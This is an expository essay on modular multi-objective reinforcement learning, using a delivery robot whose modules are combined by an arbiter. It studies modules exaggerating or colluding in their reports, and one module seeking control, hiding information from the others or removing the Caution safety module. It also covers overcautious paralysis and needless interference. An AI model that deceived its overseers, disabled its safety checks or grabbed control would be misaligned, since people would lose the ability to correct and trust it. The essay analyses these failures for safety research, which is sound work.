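*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) starts from the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI, all of which require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the remedy as giving each factor its own reward, so that the learner receives a list of numbers instead of a single number.

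*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) defended this approach against a paper claiming that maximising a single reward could produce general intelligence. That paper imagined an agent that receives 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues note that this closely resembles a well-known AI safety warning, in which a machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

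Separate modules could catch one another's mistakes. If Delivery and Caution each miss one obstacle in ten, and their errors are independent, both miss only one obstacle in a hundred. But if they share a camera that fails, both miss every obstacle.

A cautious module could also block a plan that is excellent for delivering parcels but terrible for people. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, suggest that blocking such plans would limit the damage from a badly chosen measure. A system that pursues one measure often raises it without achieving what the measure stands for, and it pushes each measure less hard if none may dominate. Smith and colleagues did not test this idea.

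Finally, a conflict at the arbiter can serve as a warning. Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect uncertainty about which trade-off people would prefer, and ask someone or shut down safely. After an accident, engineers could examine the trade-off behind the decision, whereas with a single reward they would learn only that the chosen action had the highest value.

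These arguments are about objectives, and a single learner can have several objectives without competing modules. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that the motivation of a system made of agents depends on how the agents are organised as well as on what each pursues. Adding a Caution module therefore doesn't make a robot cautious unless the arbitration rule gives that module enough influence.

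### Exaggerated claims

The delivery robot's Q-values add up to 11 for delivering, 17 for recharging and 16 for waiting. If the Delivery module reports 17 for delivering, although its actual estimate is 10, the total for delivering rises to 18 and the robot delivers instead of recharging. Delivery then gets 10 instead of 7, and Caution gets 0 instead of 4.

A module will learn to exaggerate if training reinforces whatever reports bring it more reward, as with postings on a blackboard. Ordinary Q-decomposition avoids this by moving each value towards the rewards that follow, so a report of 17 would fall back towards the true value of 10. A module that could predict the effect of its own reports might exaggerate even without such training, though this is conjecture.

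The other modules could learn to exaggerate too. Suppose the arbiter limits every value to between 0 and 20, and each module sends 20 for its highest-valued action and 0 for the others. All three actions then tie. If the arbiter picks one at random, the modules' expected values are 6.67, 4 and 4, compared with 7, 6 and 4 under honest reports, so no module gains. Delivery could then do slightly better by also sending 20 for recharging, making recharging win. The reports would increasingly reflect each module's predictions about the others, and the arbiter would lose the information it needs to find a compromise.

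A better voting rule cannot fully solve this problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that every rule has such openings if it meets the following conditions:

- It always picks a single action from the modules' rankings, without using chance.
- At least three actions can win.
- The modules may rank the actions in any order.
- No module always gets its favourite among the actions that can win.

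Under any such rule, there is some situation in which a module can get an action it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

Asking for numbers instead of rankings does not help. Suppose two reports from Delivery rank the actions in the same order but lead to different actions. Delivery prefers the same one of those two actions whichever report is true, so if the true report leads to the other action, Delivery gains by sending the false one. A rule that never rewards false reports must therefore use only the rankings, and then the theorem applies.

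The theorem has exceptions. Suppose the modules only have to settle on a speed, and each prefers speeds closer to its own ideal. If the ideals are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3 metres per second, the arbiter can choose the middle one, 0.8. Caution, whose ideal is 0.3, gains nothing by reporting 0, because the middle value would still be 0.8. Choosing a module at random also removes the incentive to misreport, but it makes the robot dither. The theorem doesn't show that modules will find or use the opportunities to gain by misreporting.

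### Making control cost something

Payments are another possible solution. In a *Vickrey auction*, bidders submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose control is worth 10 to Delivery. If the highest rival bid is 8, an honest bid of 10 wins and Delivery pays 8. A bid of 17 would have the same result. If the highest rival bid is 12, a bid of 17 wins, but Delivery pays 12 for something worth 10. Bidding less than 10 can only make Delivery lose when it could have won for less than 10. Honest bidding is therefore the best strategy, whatever the others bid.

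A simple auction gives control to one module, so it would miss compromises. In a more general version, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each module reports a value for every action. The mechanism picks the action with the highest total and charges each module the value the others lose because of its presence. Without Delivery, the other two modules would choose waiting, which is worth 13 to them in total.

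| | Delivery reports honestly | Delivery reports 17 for delivering |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | Recharge | Deliver |
| Total for the other two modules | 10 | 1 |
| Delivery's payment | 13 − 10 = 3 | 13 − 1 = 12 |
| What the action is really worth to Delivery | 7 | 10 |
| What remains after payment | 4 | −2 |

The exaggeration still changes what the robot does, but now Delivery loses by it.

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) describes learning systems built around a Vickrey auction. Each system consists of many simple agents, and each agent can perform one action.

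1. Every agent bids for the right to act in the current state.
2. The highest bidder performs its action and pays the second-highest bid.
3. It receives any reward from the environment. It also receives the highest bid at the next step, multiplied by the discount factor, as if it had sold the new state to the next winner.

The winner's profit is therefore

r + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now)

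An agent that moves the system closer to a distant goal can earn something immediately, because the next agent will pay more for a promising state.

Chang and colleagues prove that honest bids lead to the best policy for the whole system. If an agent's payoff is based on the true value of its action to the system, honest bidding is its best strategy whatever the others do. But if the payoff depends on later bids, honest bidding is only a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent can gain by changing its own bid while the others keep theirs. There can also be other, much worse equilibria.

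In one example, control is worth 1 to the first agent and 2 to the second, but they bid 100 and 0. The first agent wins and pays nothing. To take over, the second would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100 for something worth 2, so the wrong agent stays in control. The remedy is to create at least two agents for every action. An agent's copy places the same value on control, so competition between them pushes the price towards that value.

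Their experiments support this remedy in small worlds. In a test with one state and four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the system with copies learned the most accurate bids. In a chain of states with a reward at one end, systems without copies failed to learn the best policy. But copies were not always enough. In one version, a winner received the next step's highest bid while the next winner paid only the second-highest. The agent for moving away from the reward then outbid the agent for moving towards it, even when both had copies. The most successful version gave each winner exactly what the next winner paid.

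A later paper, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), compared the auction system with PPO, a standard training method for a single learner. Both first learned a sequence of three actions, and then the task changed so that only the last action had to be different. The auction system adapted 13.9 times more efficiently. But this was a minimal example, and the proof behind the paper's explanation covers only sequences of decisions without cycles, so it would not apply to a robot that keeps returning to its charger.

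All the money in these auctions comes from a single reward. The experiments therefore show how self-interested parts can serve one goal, but not how many late parcels are worth one collision. Copies might also fail to create competition between drives. In the experiments, each copy earned money only when it won. But two copies of the Delivery module would both be rewarded when the parcel arrived, whichever had control, so neither would have a reason to outbid the other.

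Payments also require a budget. If Caution spent its whole budget during a busy morning, it could not stop the robot in the afternoon. A designer could exempt Caution from paying, but then it could exaggerate freely.

Modules that cooperate can exaggerate their reports without paying anything. Suppose Recharge and Caution both report 100 for waiting. The robot waits, and neither module pays, because the other's report alone would have produced the same result. Compared with honest reports, Caution gains 4 and Recharge loses 1. Recharge therefore has no reason to help in a single decision, but over many decisions Caution could support Recharge in return when the battery is low.

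Chang and colleagues do not rule this out. Their proof lets them analyse each step separately, and they write that without it they would have to treat the whole society as a repeated game, "a non-trivial challenge". Vamplew and colleagues similarly worry that software trading electricity for households might learn to submit bluff bids or manipulate the market. The analogy is limited because those traders are separate agents with different owners. The designer of a single robot has more control and can, for example, keep each module's bids secret from the others. That would make deals harder, though modules might still infer the bids from what the robot does.

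### Different rewards for different parts

Separate rewards might also make a system more honest. Vamplew and colleagues describe a brain model by the researcher Steven Byrnes, in which one kind of dopamine signal trains basic goals, another trains movements, and a third corrects errors. Byrnes argues that a safe and highly capable AI may need a similar division.

One of his examples is a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the song should receive more reward when the song improves. But the bird also has to decide how much time to spend practising, and practice is most useful when the bird sings badly. One reward cannot guide both the song and the decision to practise, so the bird's brain uses two.

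As another example, suppose a camper wakes up to see a huge spider running towards him, and the fright changes every part of his brain in whatever way would make such frights rarer. He might learn to close the tent, but he might also learn to stop noticing spiders. Perception therefore has to learn from how accurate it is, not from how pleasant its results are. In the delivery robot, training Delivery's forecasts for accuracy would likewise remove one reason for them to become exaggerated.

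Byrnes applies this to an AI that designs solar panels and reports to people. If progress on the panels is the reward for everything it does, it may choose words that help get panels built, even if those words mislead. He would train the part that chooses the words on a separate reward for clear, honest communication.

Parts with different goals may try to deceive or manipulate one another. Byrnes accepts that this could happen and is especially concerned about a stage in training when the system can already undermine the tools people use to inspect it but does not yet have the right motivation. But he argues that designers face such conflicts anyway, because training and human feedback also push the AI toward goals other than its current ones.

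He also argues that a divided system can be stable. Someone who owns a chess program has no reason to change its goal of winning at chess, even though they care about other things. This argument depends on the program being limited. If it could pursue its goal by any available means, the owner would need its goals to be compatible with their own.

One critic replied that evolution could test millions of birds in a fairly stable environment. Engineers may have to build self-modifying systems whose surroundings change quickly and whose modules differ unpredictably in ability. A balance that worked in training might then break down. Another critic suggested that one reward could be enough for a learner that explored for a long time, but later withdrew most of this objection because it had assumed a perfect reward signal. The exchange relies on thought experiments and comparisons with animals,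 so its conclusions about advanced AI are conjecture.

### Forecasts that the arbiter cannot check

Modules that don't deceive the arbiter can still make mistakes, and an arbiter that has less knowledge than they do may be unable to detect them. Adding up three numbers takes almost no intelligence, but judging whether they are right may require as much knowledge as producing them.

Past results help in checking forecasts of common events but much less with rare ones. Suppose Delivery forecasts that a faster route carries a collision risk of 1 in 10,000 per trip, when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The chance of completing 1,000 trips without a collision is about 90 per cent at the forecast risk and 37 per cent at the true risk, so even a long test would often fail to reveal the error. For an accident that can happen only once, there may be no useful record.

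Hearsay-II had trouble with unreliable ratings, and the learned arbiter failed once it had extra modules with no preferences. Both cases show that an arbiter depends heavily on what its modules send. But neither system had modules more capable than their arbiter, and nothing in either was trying to mislead it, so the claim that very capable modules would exploit a weaker arbiter is conjecture.

The most natural reply is to compare the modules' forecasts. If Caution forecasts a much higher risk than another module does for the same route, the arbiter can choose a slower route or ask a person, even if it can't tell which forecast is right. This works only if the modules make different mistakes, and modules trained on the same data may not. A language model acting as arbiter could read the modules' reasons, but it would have its own biases.

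A designer can also increase the modules' abilities gradually. Bostrom discusses arrangements in which existing agents test a slightly more capable version before it gains more influence. Each check then has to cover only a small increase in ability. But small errors could accumulate over many steps, and the method takes time that competing developers may not want to spend.

### How one module could stay in control

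Capture can begin with a simple mistake in the reward scale. The rabbit with oversized wolf rewards and the Ms. Pac-Man player that replayed recorded moves both show that one module can dominate a sum. But in both cases the researchers had set how large the numbers were, and no module had learned to seek control.

A module might learn to do so if its present actions affect later arbitration. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot can take either of two routes, with equal reward along the way. At the end of the first, the arbiter will choose to deliver, which is worth 10 to Delivery. At the end of the second, it will choose to recharge, which is worth 7. Delivery's values for the routes depend on what it assumes about later actions.

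| Delivery's assumption | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| It will control the robot afterwards | 9 | 9 |
| The arbiter will choose as it really does | 9 | 6.3 |

Under the first assumption, which Q-learning uses, Delivery gains nothing by seeking influence because it already expects to have full control. Under the second, Delivery prefers the route that leads to more influence. Summed Q-values are correct only under the second assumption, so a designer cannot simply avoid it.

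This preference is not necessarily a problem with honest summing, because the totals for the two routes also include what Recharge and Caution would gain or lose. Laroche and colleagues proved that the resulting policy maximizes the total reward. Under a winner-take-all rule, the module in control can ignore the other modules' losses, and each of its choices may then make it more likely to win again.

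The module in control can also affect what the other modules observe. If the robot spends most of its time facing the parcel shelves, for example, Caution receives little information about people approaching from behind and may report that everything is safe. This can happen without anyone intending it, because facing the shelves helps with deliveries. Giving Caution its own sensors would help, as would an arbiter that slows the robot when information is missing.

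A more capable system might be able to change the arbiter or remove a module. Suppose the order of priority is Caution, Delivery, Recharge. In the crowded corridor, the robot waits, which scores 3 for Delivery. Without the Caution module, it would deliver, which scores 10. Delivery's score would also be higher in every later crowd, so removing Caution could outweigh a large temporary loss.

Caution has first priority, so it could block its own removal, but only if its values reflect the danger. Removing software does not cause an immediate collision. If Caution's values are calculated as though it will control every later step, the calculation still has the robot waiting in the crowd after the removal. The value of removal is then 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, almost as high as the value of waiting now. If the calculation correctly includes the robot driving into the crowd, the value is 0. Assuming continued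 control keeps a module from seeking control, but it can also keep the module from blocking the loss of control it needs.

The best reply is that a module can remove a rival only if the system has an action that does so. A designer can store the arbiter and the list of modules where the robot cannot change them, and require a person to approve any update. This is easy for a robot whose only actions are movements, but it would be harder for a system that writes software or helps train its own successor. Such a system might also rewrite itself to pursue a single utility function, as Omohundro predicts. The argument that summed values lead to influence-seeking is sound in the small example, but its relevance to highly capable systems is conjecture.

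### A safety module with too little or too much power

A safety module can lose without any deception or tampering. Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot three more modules, for express parcels, fragile parcels and returns, each with the same values as the Delivery module. The totals become 41 for delivering, 38 for recharging and 25 for waiting, so the robot now drives into the crowd. Under a summing rule, every new module that favours the same action reduces the relative influence of the other modules.

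Designers can protect a safety module with a more conservative rule. *Maximin* chooses the action whose lowest value for any module is highest. A threshold rule first tries to bring safety up to a minimum level and then maximises the main objective. *Soft maximin* adds up the modules' values, but first transforms them so that large losses count much more than large gains. The version that did best in the tests by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas replaces each value x with

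ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A gain of 4 then counts as about 1.6, while a loss of 4 counts as about −53.6.

The next table shows the delivery robot's values relative to waiting. Delivering is a gain of 7 for the Delivery module but a loss of 4 for Recharge and 8 for Caution. Recharging is a gain of 4 for Delivery and 1 for Recharge, but a loss of 4 for Caution.

| Rule | Deliver | Recharge | Wait | Choice |
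|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −5 | 1 | 0 | Recharge |
| Maximin | −8 | −4 | 0 | Wait |
| Soft maximin | −3,031 | −51 | 0 | Wait |
| Soft maximin, all values divided by 100 | −0.056 | 0.008 | 0 | Recharge |

Soft maximin protects Caution when the modules' values are large, but behaves almost exactly like a sum when they are very small. Dividing every module's values by the same amount can therefore change the choice, which would not happen under ordinary summing.

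In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested this problem in four small grid worlds. They compared a threshold rule with four alternatives and scaled either the main reward or the safety reward from a hundredth to a hundred times its original size. After 5,000 rounds of training, the best alternative and the threshold rule performed almost equally well, so the rules differed mainly in how many mistakes the agents made while learning.

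In one world, the agent carried bottles that could fall and break. The soft maximin rule in the formula averaged 5.57 points during training, compared with 2.55 for the threshold rule. In another world, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal and could push it irreversibly into a corner. With the original rewards, three of the five rules averaged between 10.5 and 11.1. When the researchers divided the safety reward by ten, all five averaged below −14. This is evidence that a safety objective can lose its influence even under rules designed to protect it.

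The opposite failure is paralysis, in which an agent stops taking useful actions. Smith and colleagues report that this sometimes happened during learning in earlier tests of threshold rules, because the risk of crossing the safety threshold was too high. Those agents had one main objective and one safety objective.

More modules could make paralysis much more common. Suppose every action has a 10 per cent chance of harming any given module, each module can veto an action that harms it, and these chances are independent. An action then passes 81 per cent of the time with two modules, but only about 4 per cent of the time with 30. With 30 modules, a robot choosing among ten actions would have no acceptable option about 65 per cent of the time. Smith and colleagues make the same argument without these numbers. They tested only two objectives, so the prediction for large systems remains untested.

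They suggest asking a person for help when the conservative rule blocks an action that simple summing would have chosen and there is no other usable plan. In the table, the delivery robot meets the first condition, since the sum favours recharging and soft maximin favours waiting. If it also has no other usable plan, the robot could ask whether it may drive slowly through the crowd to the charger. The answer could also help the designer adjust the rule. But if the robot asks every few minutes, people may start approving its requests without thinking.

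Standing still is not always safe. A robot that stops in a doorway may block people who need to leave, and one that waits too long may run out of power in a dangerous place. Waiting is a good default only if the designer has checked what happens when the robot does nothing.

A cautious drive can even cause harmful interference. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that some side-effect penalties give an agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that other agents make. A delivery robot with such a penalty might stop a visitor from opening a parcel, because nobody can restore the seal. Part of the paper's remedy is to compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The visitor would have opened the parcel anyway, so the robot would have no reason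 to interfere.
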